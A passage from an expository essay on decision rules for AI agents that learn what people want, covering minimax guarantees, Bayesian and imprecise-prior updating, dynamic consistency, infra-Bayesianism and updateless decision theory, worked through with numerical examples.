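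If V is infinite, the theorem can fail even with mixing. In Wald's example, two players each name a positive integer and the larger one wins. Suppose the candidates are the positive integers, and the agent gains 1 if it names a larger number than the correct candidate and loses 1 if it names a smaller one. For any mixed policy, some candidate is so large that the agent almost always loses, so the left side of the equation is −1. For any prior, the agent can name a number so large that it almost always wins, so the right side is 1.

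Extra conditions rule out such cases. Duanmu and colleagues prove the theorem for a compact set of possible truths (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) when the risk satisfies a continuity condition. They also prove a version for any decision problem by allowing priors that assign infinitesimal probabilities. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) uses a standard version that assumes finitely many actions, bounded losses and a technical condition on the distributions of the data. A designer with a short list of candidates doesn't need these extra conditions or infinitesimal probabilities.

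### When a minimax agent ignores good evidence

A minimax agent may ignore informative evidence. *Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities* (Giang and Shenoy, 2013) gives the example of a manufacturer that repairs travel clocks. Cleaning a clock costs $0.20 and replacing the works costs $0.50. If the works are damaged, cleaning fails and the manufacturer has to replace them too, for a total of $0.70. The customer's description of the fault is evidence, because a damaged clock has stopped completely with probability 0.7 and a dirty one with probability 0.1.

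A sensible policy is to replace the works if the clock has stopped and clean it otherwise. On average this costs $0.23 for a dirty clock and $0.56 for a damaged one. The minimax policy is to replace the works every time, which costs $0.50 for either kind. That is 27 cents more for a dirty clock and 6 cents less for a damaged one. Giang and Shenoy consider this too cautious and object that the minimax rule gives no special role to the data actually observed.

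The objection is fair for the clocks but not in general. A minimax agent uses evidence only when doing so raises its lowest score, and in Taylor's example it does follow its observation. A damaged clock, however, costs at least $0.50 under every policy, and replacing every clock already limits the cost to that amount, so no evidence can improve the worst case. The household robot is in the same position. Boxing the papers scores 3 on both candidates, and nothing scores higher on "keep", so the robot boxes them without watching its owner.

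Some statisticians avoid this by minimising the largest regret, as *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* does. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done had it known the truth. Always using the box has a regret of 9 on "clear", so a robot that minimises the largest regret would watch its owner. If she ignored the pile, it would throw the papers out with probability 0.87. This policy scores about 10 on "clear" and 1 on "keep", so it doesn't lose on either candidate.

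But minimising regret doesn't guarantee this. If the robot couldn't watch her, it would throw the papers out with probability 0.28, giving an expected loss of about 3.5 units under "keep". The designer could restore the guarantee by minimising regret only among policies that score at least zero on every candidate.

### Principals with different beliefs

A theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows how evidence shifts the balance between utility functions over time. It concerns an agent that acts for two principals, Alice and Bob, who have different utility functions and different beliefs. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that can't be improved for either of them without making the other worse off. If they had the same beliefs, then by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the agent could maximise a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights.

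Their example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake is 90 per cent likely to be red and 10 per cent likely to be green, and Bob believes the reverse. Neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake in half gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs.

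A robot with fixed weights can't match this. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob everything. Between one third and two thirds it splits the cake, and above two thirds it gives Alice everything. The colour can affect its choice only when her weight is exactly one third or two thirds, because two options then tie, and in either case either Alice or Bob can expect at most 20.

Critch and Russell's theorem describes what the robot should do instead. Suppose that it has taken actions a and seen observations o. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, each next action α maximises

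$$w_1\,P_1(o \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o, a, \alpha] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o, a, \alpha]$$

where the expectations assume that the robot goes on to follow the same policy. P₁ and 𝔼₁ use Alice's beliefs, and P₂ and 𝔼₂ use Bob's. Each principal's weight is multiplied by the probability that he or she gave to the observations, so it shifts towards the one who predicted them better. With equal starting weights and a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5 and splitting it scores 10.

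The theorem assumes that the robot remembers everything and can choose at random between policies at the start. It also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

Critch and Russell's theorem applies to Taylor's rule if each principal stands for a candidate utility function, though they don't make this connection. Alice's utility function becomes v₁, and her beliefs become what the agent expects if v₁ is correct. The weights become a prior, and the theorem's shift in weight becomes ordinary Bayesian updating. The cake example then has the same structure as Taylor's example. The colour is an observation that is right 90 per cent of the time, the payoffs are 30, 0 and 20, and the break-even accuracy is two thirds. Following the colour is also the minimax policy, since it scores 27 on both candidates and is optimal under a 50/50 prior.

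Critch (2017) comes close to this reading in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work. He considers treating the weights as beliefs about a hidden variable that determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct, but finds this a bit unnatural because it ties facts about the world to what ought to be done. The tie is easier to accept for an agent learning what its owner wants, because what she wants affects what she does.

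Pareto optimality alone does not determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a policy serving only one player can be Pareto-optimal, and that his theorem does not account for what each player could get without an agreement. Taylor's rule takes the candidates' weights from the least favourable prior and uses shutdown, which scores zero under each candidate, as the fallback.

If Alice and Bob had given the observations the same probability, their relative weights would not have changed. The same is true of Taylor's agent when O already contains the evidence.

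## Why conditioning on what is known stops the learning

Taylor's second rule lets an agent learn which candidate is correct, but only from evidence that O leaves open. She noticed that this conflicts with her reasons for wanting a large O, and she saw no clear way to resolve the conflict without weakening the guarantee. In steps, the argument is:

1. The guarantee should hold given everything that people know.
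2. O must therefore contain a great deal of information.
3. A rich O screens off later evidence about the correct utility function.
4. Evidence that is equally probable under every candidate can't help a minimax agent choose between them.
5. So the agent doesn't learn.

The first step rests on cases like the two houses, where a robot sacrificed its owner's papers for a gain in a house that may not exist. The second step follows from the first, and the third is the doubtful one. The agent also ignores whatever O itself implies about the candidates, a problem these steps leave out.

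### Evidence that is already in O

In the example with payoffs of 5, 0 and 3, the agent's best advance plan was to follow an observation that is right three times in four, which scored 3.75 on each candidate. Suppose people have already seen o₁, so the designer puts it into O. Given o₁, each outcome's score is its utility, as it was when there was no observation. The agent therefore compromises, and it would do the same if people had seen o₂.

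Conditioning on o₁ cancels the evidence it provides. In the advance calculation, choosing x₁ after o₁ adds 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 to the score on v₁, while choosing x₂ adds 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 to the score on v₂. The likelihoods 0.75 and 0.25 make x₁ the better choice. Conditioning on o₁ divides each candidate's contribution by its likelihood, which turns both numbers back into 5. Stronger evidence cancels in the same way. Ten independent observations of o₁ favour v₁ by 59,049 to 1, but the agent still compromises when all ten are in O.

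A Bayesian agent retains the evidence by multiplying its prior by the likelihoods. If it starts at 50/50 and sees o₁, it gives v₁ a probability of 0.75, expects 3.75 from x₁ and chooses it. Its posterior already includes everything that O implies about v. The minimax agent has no prior to update, so it doesn't retain this information. The one exception is evidence that is impossible under some candidate. The candidate's expected utility given that evidence is undefined, so the designer has to remove the candidate from V.

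In this example, the minimax rule is more restrictive than the guarantee. If zero is the status quo, x₁ scores no worse on v₂ than shutdown would, so an agent that chose among the safe policies by Bayesian average could pick x₁. The guarantee restricts the agent only when a mistake is worse than shutdown. If x₁ scored −5 on v₂, the agent could choose x₁ with a probability of at most 3/8 and would have to compromise the rest of the time, because at 3/8 the expected score on v₂ is zero. This limit would stay the same however many observations the agent made.

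### Evidence that is still to come

Later evidence can also be useless if O contains a fact that gives o₁ the same probability r under both candidates. Following the observation then scores 5r on v₁ and 5(1 − r) on v₂. The lower score is at most 2.5, so the agent prefers the compromise.

The same reasoning applies to any payoffs. If each observation has the same probability under every candidate, a policy that responds to the observations produces the same lottery over outcomes whichever candidate is correct. The agent could have produced that lottery by randomising its actions without observing anything. An uninformative observation therefore helps only an agent that has no other source of randomness.

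The fourth step is therefore sound for an agent that can mix policies, as long as the step refers only to evidence about v. The agent can still find out where the papers are, or whether it is raining, and act on that.

A Bayesian agent also learns nothing about v from redundant evidence, but it doesn't need to, because the fact in O that made the evidence redundant has already changed its posterior. The minimax agent ignores that fact and then learns nothing from the later evidence.

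### How much a realistic O screens off

A large O doesn't necessarily screen off anything. Suppose O records what the household robot's owner did on the last hundred afternoons. Suppose also that each afternoon, independently of the others, she reads a sheet with probability 0.1 if "clear" is correct and 0.9 if "keep" is correct. Those probabilities still hold tomorrow, whatever the record contains, so tomorrow's evidence is as informative as any earlier afternoon's.

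This can produce strange behaviour. Suppose O contains ten observations of o₁ and the agent will see one more observation before it acts. Its best plan, which scores 3.75 on each candidate, is to follow the new observation alone. If it sees o₂, it chooses x₂, although the eleven observations together favour v₁ by 19,683 to 1.

O screens off later behaviour only if it includes something through which a person's wants affect what she does. Suppose the owner plans her day in a diary each morning and then follows the plan. She is more likely to write "go through the papers" if she needs them. But once the entry is in O, she is equally likely to read them that afternoon under both candidates. A complete description of her brain would screen off everything she later did, since her wants affect her actions only through her brain, but no designer could write one down.

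But O is supposed to contain everything people know, and people know a lot about what they want. If the owner believes that she needs the papers, a complete O includes that belief. Her answer to "May I throw these out?" then has the same probability under both candidates, because it depends on what she believes. So a complete O would screen off much of what people could tell the agent, which is some of the most useful evidence. The agent could still learn from evidence that nobody has yet, such as how people will react to something they have never encountered.

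Partial screening can be enough to make the agent ignore an observation. With payoffs of 5, 0 and 3, the agent acts on an observation only if it is right more than 60 per cent of the time. If something in O reduced its accuracy from 75 to 58 per cent, the agent would compromise instead. Several weak observations can still be useful together if they are independent given O, so a realistic O may slow the learning from later evidence without stopping it. The loss of the evidence inside O is more severe, because under the minimax rule that evidence counts only if it rules a possibility out entirely.

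### Starting from every possible prior

Statisticians who represent uncertainty by a set of priors have the same difficulty learning from evidence they already have. Minimising over the candidates gives the same result as minimising over every prior on them, because a weighted average of scores can't be lower than the lowest score. A set that contains every prior is called "vacuous". *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) cites the statistician Peter Walley's proof that vacuous prior beliefs lead to vacuous posterior beliefs, whatever the type and amount of data.

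In Taylor's example, observing o₁ changes a prior probability p for v₁ to 3p/(1 + 2p). A prior of 0.25 becomes 0.5, and a prior of 0.5 becomes 0.75. But as p ranges from 0 to 1, so does the posterior, so the set of posteriors is the same as the set of priors even though the individual probabilities have moved towards v₁.

Walley's remedy was near-ignorance, a set of priors that is vacuous about some questions but not all. Suppose an unknown proportion ϑ of a population is ill. Under near-ignorance, the probability that the next patient is ill may start anywhere between 0 and 1, but the set still excludes some beliefs about ϑ. In the best-known version, the imprecise Dirichlet model, each prior works like a fixed number of imaginary earlier patients, divided between ill and healthy in any proportion. If there are two imaginary patients and eight of the first ten real patients are ill, the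 probability for the next patient narrows to between 8/12 and 10/12, so the statistician has learned from the data.

This works when the statistician can see directly who is ill. Piatti and colleagues consider a latent variable, meaning one that nobody can observe except through an imperfect indicator such as a medical test. Let f be any bounded, continuous function of ϑ, with minimum f_min and maximum f_max. They prove that if

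- f has a vacuous expectation beforehand, so that its lowest and highest expected values over the set of priors are f_min and f_max, and
- the likelihood P(e | ϑ) of the data e is continuous and strictly positive for every ϑ,

then the data leave that range unchanged:

$$\inf_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_p[f \mid e] = f_{\min}, \qquad \sup_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_p[f \mid e] = f_{\max}$$

A test meets the second condition whenever false positives and false negatives are both possible, however rare they are. Suppose each kind of error occurs 1 per cent of the time and all of a hundred patients test positive. If nobody were ill, the probability of this would be 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is not zero. Someone who began sufficiently sure that almost nobody was ill would still dismiss every result as a false positive. A near-ignorance set contains priors that extreme, because without them the expectation would not have been vacuous.

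Piatti and colleagues give the exact conditions under which the imprecise Dirichlet model can learn from a test with finitely many possible results. The highest probability that the next patient is ill stays at 1 until the test gives a result that an ill patient could never produce, and the lowest stays at 0 until it gives a result that only an ill patient could produce.

A person's wants are latent in this sense because others can infer them only from what she says and does. The theorem concerns proportions in a population, so Walley's simpler result is the relevant one for a single unknown utility function, but the obstacle is the same. Ramachandran and Amir model an expert's choices with an exponential likelihood, which gives every action a positive probability under every reward function, so no behaviour can rule out a reward function.

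Piatti and colleagues suggest that statisticians may need to start from beliefs stronger than near-ignorance. If every prior in Taylor's example had to give each candidate a probability of at least 0.2, two observations of o₁ would raise the lowest posterior for v₁ to 0.69. The agent would then choose x₁, with a lowest expected utility of 3.46. But this protects weighted averages of the candidates, not each candidate separately, so if a mistake were more harmful than in the example, the agent's choice could lose utility under v₂.

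### Plans that the agent later rejects

The conditioned agent rejects the plan it would have made in advance. This dynamic inconsistency also affects agents with smaller sets of priors. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler characterise a decision maker who applies the minimax rule to a closed, convex set C of probability distributions.

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, show how such a person can change her mind. Their urn is the standard one, with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. She believes that between 15 and 45 are blue. Someone draws a ball and tells her whether it is green before revealing its colour. Her worst-case chances of winning two bets are:

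| What she has heard | Bet on "red or green" | Bet on "blue or green" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "It isn't green" | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| "It is green" | 1 | 1 |

At first she prefers "blue or green". If she hears that the ball isn't green, she prefers the other bet, and if she hears that it is green, she no longer cares. Either way, she no longer prefers her original bet. The uncertainty about blue and the uncertainty about green had cancelled out, and the announcement stops them from cancelling. Taylor's advance plan depends on a similar cancellation. Choosing x₁ after o₁ is good for v₁ and choosing x₂ after o₂ is good for v₂, but once the agent conditions on one observation, the choice planned for the other no longer compensates.

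Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, distinguish three ways of dealing with such conflicts. A myopic agent does what looks best at each moment, a sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them, and a resolute agent sticks to its original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that all three lead to choices a rational person would be embarrassed to make. Their example uses an urn of 120 balls, 40 black and the rest red or yellow in unknown proportion, and a winning bet pays 10.

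The myopic person can have the bet "black or yellow" for free. For a small fee, she can instead have a bet that wins on yellow and lets her choose between black and red if the ball isn't yellow. She pays, intending to choose red, because "red or yellow" is certain to cover 80 balls. When she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she switches to black. She has now paid a fee for "black or yellow", which she could have had for free.

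The resolute person avoids this, but her choices depend on money she has already spent. Suppose she can buy a bet that pays 10 if the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, she then chooses whether to bet on black or red. At a price of 3, she buys the first bet and plans to choose red, with a worst-case value of 3.67. At prices above 3.33, she doesn't buy it and plans to choose black. Once she knows the ball isn't yellow, the two situations differ only in what she spent earlier, yet she bets on red in one and black in the other.

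Another proposal is to discard whichever priors would make her abandon her plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs about the ball after the same announcement would then depend on whether she had paid. She would put the probability of red between one third and two thirds if she had paid, and between zero and two thirds if she hadn't.

Their criticism doesn't extend to Bewley's rule, which they set aside. But under a rule that only checks whether a plan beats the status quo on every candidate, a plan can also pass in advance and fail later. If a wrong choice in Taylor's example scored −5 instead of 0, the plan to follow the observation would score 2.5 on each candidate in advance and pass. After o₁, the chosen outcome x₁ would score −5 on v₂ and fail.

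### Refusing free information

The sophisticated person may pay to avoid learning something. In Epstein and Schneider's urn, betting on "blue or green" before the announcement gives her a worst-case chance of winning of 0.67. She knows that if she waits and hears that the ball isn't green, she will choose red. Judged before the announcement, that plan has a worst-case chance of 0.5. She would therefore give up as much as a sixth of the prize not to hear the announcement. Under Good's theorem, a Bayesian would be willing to hear it.

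Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject a comparison that supporters of such preferences might make, between her and a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes because he expects to be tempted. Someone who dislikes the consequences of her own model of uncertainty can change the model, whereas a smoker can't reason away a physical craving.

For Taylor's agent, evidence that bears only on v neither helps nor hurts. If the agent conditions on the observation before acting, it will choose the compromise whatever it sees and score 3, the same as it would without the observation. It would refuse the observation only if looking lowered its score. But it would give up as much as 0.75 units to bind itself to the advance plan.

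Facts about the world are different. The robot that averaged over two houses would score 4 on each candidate if it kept to its plan, but only 1.5 if it recalculated after seeing which house it was in, so it would prefer to commit to the plan beforehand. But the designer wants it to recalculate, because that stops it from throwing out papers that a real owner may need. Here the conditional guarantee requires the change of mind that Al-Najjar and Weinstein call irrational.

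### Rectangular sets of priors

Epstein and Schneider give a condition that removes the inconsistency. Suppose the agent will learn whether an event F has occurred. Any prior consists of a probability for F, a distribution over outcomes given F, and a distribution over outcomes given not-F. A set C is rectangular if these parts are interchangeable, so that for any three priors m, p and p′ in C, the mixture

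$$m(F)\,p(\cdot \mid F) + m(\text{not-}F)\,p'(\cdot \mid \text{not-}F)$$

is also in C. With more stages, the same condition applies at each one. Under their other axioms, they prove that a decision maker who uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when her set is rectangular and she updates each prior by Bayes' rule.

Her beliefs about the urn of 90 balls aren't rectangular. The smallest rectangular set containing them includes priors that put the probability of red as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.56, even though she knows that it is one third. With this larger set, the worst-case chances are 0.5 for "red or green" and 0.44 for "blue or green". She now prefers "red or green" from the beginning, so she is consistent, but she has lost the preference that the example was meant to explain. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency is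 problematic in this setting, though they find it natural in many others. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what she will learn. If she were going to be told whether the ball is red, her original set would already be rectangular.

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, defend the enlargement by separating what the evidence supports from what a cautious person uses to make choices. In their example, an urn of 100 balls has as many red balls as yellow and as many blue as pink, so a bet on "blue or yellow" has exactly an even chance of winning. Once the decision maker learns that the drawn ball is "red or blue", or that it is "yellow or pink", that chance could be anything from 0 to 1. She keeps the equal numbers as her objective information but chooses with the enlarged set, under which the chance of winning is uncertain from the start.

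For Taylor's agent, the enlargement would make the problem worse. Each state now pairs the correct candidate with the observation. The original priors disagree about the candidates but agree that the observation is 75 per cent accurate. Recombining their parts produces a prior under which v₂ is correct whenever the agent sees o₁, and v₁ is correct whenever it sees o₂. The lowest score for following the observation is then 0, so the agent plans to compromise from the beginning. It no longer rejects its own plans, but it has stopped learning even from evidence that O leaves open.

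### Hill's reply

Hill (2020) argues in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that economists have formulated the consistency principle incorrectly. The principle concerns plans, and a person plans for the situations she thinks may arise. The standard argument assumes that she expects one particular kind of announcement.

Hill's example is an investor in a company that is testing a drug. She knows the drug has a one-third chance of regular performance, but she has no probabilities for good or bad performance. In the usual objection, the company will report only whether the performance is bad. But she might also think it possible that the company will report nothing. She could then prefer one of two assets after hearing "not bad" and the other after hearing nothing, so whichever she prefers today, her preference agrees with one she expects to have later. Hill proves that whenever she envisages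 at least two situations, some non-Bayesian preferences satisfy the principle in this form.

He also proves that if she is consistent and expects to learn exactly one of "bad" and "not bad", her set of priors must be rectangular. So a consistent person with the preferences in the urn example must expect to learn something other than what the theorist assumed.

Hill explains refusals of information in a similar way. Suppose the investor already expects to hear whether the performance is regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. She has no reason to refuse if this adds to what she will hear, but she may refuse if it replaces it, because accepting then means giving up the other information. In general, a consistent investor never gives the offer a negative value, whatever assets are available, if and only if her set of priors after accepting lies within her set after refusing.

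Oddly, this reply implies that the investor's beliefs about the drug can depend on which report she chooses to receive. Hill compares this to insurance, where the probability of damage can depend on the policy someone buys. But insurance can make people less careful, while asking for a report doesn't change how well the drug works. Hill's other reason is stronger. If the investor's present beliefs have to agree with those she expects to hold later, a choice about what to learn can affect both.

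Even if Hill is right about people, his reply doesn't solve the problem for Taylor's agent. The designer specifies which observations are possible and how probable each one is under each candidate, so the agent knows exactly what it may learn. Hill's result requires a consistent agent to have a rectangular set when the states are pairs of candidates and observations, and such an agent ignores the observation. A resolute agent could instead follow the plan it made in advance. But if a wrong choice scored −1, the best advance plan would still be to follow the observation, with a score of 3.5 on each candidate. The agent would then choose x₁ after o₁, even though the people who had seen o₁ could calculate that this choice would lose 1 unit according to v₂.

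## Choosing the policy before seeing the evidence

An agent that recalculates after each observation may reject the plan it made beforehand, which is the problem of dynamic inconsistency. The simplest remedy is to choose one policy before any evidence arrives and follow it whatever the agent then observes. The agent can still act on what it learns about what people want, but it no longer meets the conditional guarantee.

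Suppose the right outcome scores 5, the wrong one −4, the compromise 2 and shutdown 0. The observation is right three times in four, as before. Following the observation scores 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.75 on each candidate, and always compromising scores 2. The agent therefore plans to choose x₁ after o₁ and x₂ after o₂, and this plan meets the advance guarantee.

Then the agent sees o₁ and chooses x₁. The conditional guarantee fails because, if v₂ is correct, this choice leaves people 4 units worse off, and anyone who knew about o₁ could have predicted the loss.

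The conditional guarantee still allows some learning here. After o₁, the agent may choose x₁ with probability up to one third and compromise otherwise, because at one third the expected utility on v₂ is −4/3 + 4/3 = 0. If it treats o₂ the same way, its expected score before the observation is 2.25 on each candidate, which is still better than always compromising. At this accuracy, the conditional guarantee lowers the expected score by half a unit. The loss grows as the evidence improves. With an observation that is right 99 per cent of the time, the unrestricted plan scores 4.91 and the restricted one 2.97.

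The value of the advance guarantee depends on how often the agent acts. If it made a hundred such choices, each after its own independent observation, and the utilities added up, people with v₂ could expect a total of 275 units, give or take about 40, and would almost certainly gain overall. If the agent makes only one irreversible choice, no later gains can make up for a loss.

Choosing in advance also brings back the problem of the two houses, in which the robot sacrificed its real owner's papers for a gain in a house that might not exist. A designer can reduce the risk by putting ordinary facts into O and leaving out only the evidence about what people want, but some ordinary facts are also evidence about what people want. An owner who wants to be rid of her papers is more likely to have put them out for recycling, so the robot could learn from their location both which house it is in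 and something about her wishes. If the designer puts the location into O, the robot can't use it as evidence about her wishes, but if the designer leaves it out, the robot averages over both houses again.

### The infra-Bayesian update

An agent can follow its advance plan without listing an action for every possible history. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses are each too simple to describe the world completely. It combines the minimax rule with an update rule that preserves the original plan. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa.

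When the agent makes an observation, it keeps both the observation's likelihood under each hypothesis and that hypothesis's expected payoff on the branches the observation ruled out. Because it keeps the likelihood, a hypothesis that made the observation improbable has less influence on what the agent does next. Ordinary conditioning discards the payoff on the ruled-out branches and rescales the rest.

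Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is its weight, and b is the payoff retained from earlier observations. L equals 1 on histories that fit the new observation and 0 on others, and g is the utility of a whole history. The agent then shifts and rescales all its scores together, which doesn't change their order.

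Suppose the agent in the example has seen o₁, and its plan for o₂ is to choose x₂. The branch it didn't see contributes 0.25 × (−4) = −1 for v₁ and 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 for v₂.

| Candidate | Likelihood of o₁ | Retained from the o₂ branch | Total if it chooses x₁ | Total if it compromises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.75 | −1 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| v₂ | 0.25 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 4.25 |

The lowest score is 2.75 for x₁ and 0.5 for the compromise, so the agent keeps to its plan. It needs both the likelihoods and the retained payoffs to do this. With only the likelihoods, the lowest scores would be −1 for x₁ and 0.5 for the compromise. With only the retained payoffs, they would be −0.25 and 1. In either case, the agent would abandon the plan.

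In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the retained payoffs alone determine the choice. The agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. Under the hypothesis COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that landed and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which scores 0.5 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS.

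After the coin lands heads, the agent still says "tails" as planned, because it counts the value of the tails branch along with the remaining rewards. That branch was worth 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. With these values included, the lowest score is 0.5 for saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads". An agent that looked only at the remaining rewards would have no reason to prefer either word, since each earns 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. The likelihoods wouldn't change this, because heads was equally probable under both hypotheses.

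The update preserves the agent's plan even if a better one exists. If the agent in the main example had planned to compromise after o₂, the retained payoffs would be 0.5 for v₁ and 1.5 for v₂. After o₁, the lowest score would then be 0.5 for x₁ and 2 for the compromise, so the agent would compromise. The agent therefore has to compare whole policies at the start, or it may follow a consistent but inferior plan.

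Kosoy told Daniel Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent update rule. She and Appel restated it in different mathematics and connected it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Practical work is at an early stage. Aryal and colleagues built a proof of concept for small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, their agent had lower worst-case regret than the classical learners they compared it with.

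An ordinary Bayesian agent could also carry out the plan if its designer worked out the right prior and gave it to the agent. According to *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), the minimax-optimal rule can always be viewed as conditioning on a single distribution, which in the example is the least favourable prior of 50/50. After o₁, an agent that started from this prior gives v₁ a probability of 0.75 and expects 2.75 from x₁ and 2 from the compromise.

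Neither method restores the conditional guarantee. The score of 2.75 on v₂ after o₁ is the sum of 3.75 from an observation the agent didn't make and −1 from the one it did. Kosoy told Filan that if the true environment lies anywhere in the agent's set, the agent gets at least the expected utility it calculated. That guarantee applies before the observation, but people who have v₂ and have already seen o₁ still face a loss of 4.

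### Updateless agents and value learning

Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it always follows the policy that was best under its prior. The best-known version is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which maximises average utility under the prior, whereas Taylor's rule maximises worst-case utility.

The counterfactual mugging thought experiment shows the appeal of choosing the policy first. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. After heads, an agent that updates on the result keeps its money because it has nothing to gain by paying. An updateless agent pays, accepting a certain loss because the policy was good on average, as the people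 with v₂ do after o₁.

An agent that updates would want to commit to a policy before the toss, so some researchers conclude that a superintelligent AI should be updateless from the start. Many also think such an AI would have to learn human values from evidence, because people can't write them down. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), the alignment researcher Abram Demski examines whether an agent that never updates can learn values this way.

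In his example, people value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and the AI will find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with the thing people value is worth 100 if it is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies, which are harder to make. Filling it with the wrong thing is worth nothing. The simple worry is that an updateless AI will choose rainbows whatever it observes, because under its prior they have an expected value of 50, compared with 45 for puppies.

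The forum user cousin_it replied that the worry does not account for policies that depend on what the agent observes. The policy of making whichever thing people turn out to value averages 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, more than any other policy. An updateless agent therefore adopts this policy and behaves like a learner without revising its prior. Taylor's agent uses evidence in the same way under her second rule.

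### Nosy utility functions

The reply works if each utility function counts only what happens in the world where it is correct. Demski calls a utility function a "nosy neighbor" if it also gives value to what happens in other worlds. Appel discovered and named the problem. A nosy puppy-lover wants puppies even in the world where people value rainbows. In the extreme case, both utility functions count the two worlds equally:

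| Policy | Average if each function counts only its own world | Average if each counts both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy utility functions, the best policy on average is to make rainbows everywhere. The AI ignores its evidence, and people who value puppies get nothing.

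A utility function can depend on a world that doesn't exist, because one world can contain facts about another. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and mathematics arguably contains a description of both. Demski gives the example of a person who cares about patterns in the Game of Life even when no computer is running it. The Game of Life is a simple mathematical system in which shapes on a grid evolve by fixed rules. The dependence can also be indirect, for example if a powerful being in the puppy world simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys real puppies according to what it sees there.

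A designer could give every nosy function a prior probability of zero, but human values may themselves be nosy. People who think cruelty is wrong usually think it would still be wrong in a world where everyone approved of it. A commenter under the post objected to calling the other functions "nice neighbors", because such neighbors would be indifferent to the torture of everyone around them.

The prior determines how nosy the functions must be before learning stops. Suppose each function counts the other world at a fraction n of its own. At even odds, making rainbows everywhere averages 50(1 + n), which exceeds the 95 from making what people value only if n is above 0.9. If the AI starts out 90 per cent sure that people value rainbows, the averages become 90(1 + n) and 99, so any n above 0.1 stops the learning.

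The minimax rule protects puppy-lovers from getting nothing, but it still doesn't make the agent learn what people value. When both functions count the two worlds equally, making what people value scores 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. A lottery that makes rainbows everywhere with probability 0.47, and puppies everywhere otherwise, scores about 94.7 in either case. No policy has a higher minimum, so Taylor's agent could choose by tossing a weighted coin, without ever looking at the evidence.

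### Geometric UDT

Demski's solution treats the choice of policy as a negotiation between hypotheses about values. It develops open-minded updatelessness, an idea due to Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author. Demski (2024) had defended that idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* without giving a precise rule. According to a comment under that post, the original idea was that an updateless agent could still revise its prior after becoming aware of new possibilities or thinking further about how to set a prior.

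*Geometric UDT* first divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. It then chooses a fallback policy, π_b, for the case where the parties can't agree. The fallback is whatever an agent that updates in the ordinary way would do. Demski suggests an agent that maximises expected utility under its revised beliefs, or one that picks a hypothesis at random according to its revised probability and acts on it, a method known as Thompson sampling. Finally, the agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the gains over the fallback:

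$$\arg\max_{\pi}\;\prod_{i}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u \mid H_i, \pi] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid H_i, \pi_b]\Big)$$

This is the Nash bargaining solution. Because it multiplies the gains, it favours deals in which everyone benefits. For example, it prefers gains of 4 and 4, whose product is 16, to gains of 9 and 1, whose product is 9, although the total is smaller. In a variant, Demski raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability, so that splitting a hypothesis into several similar ones makes less difference.

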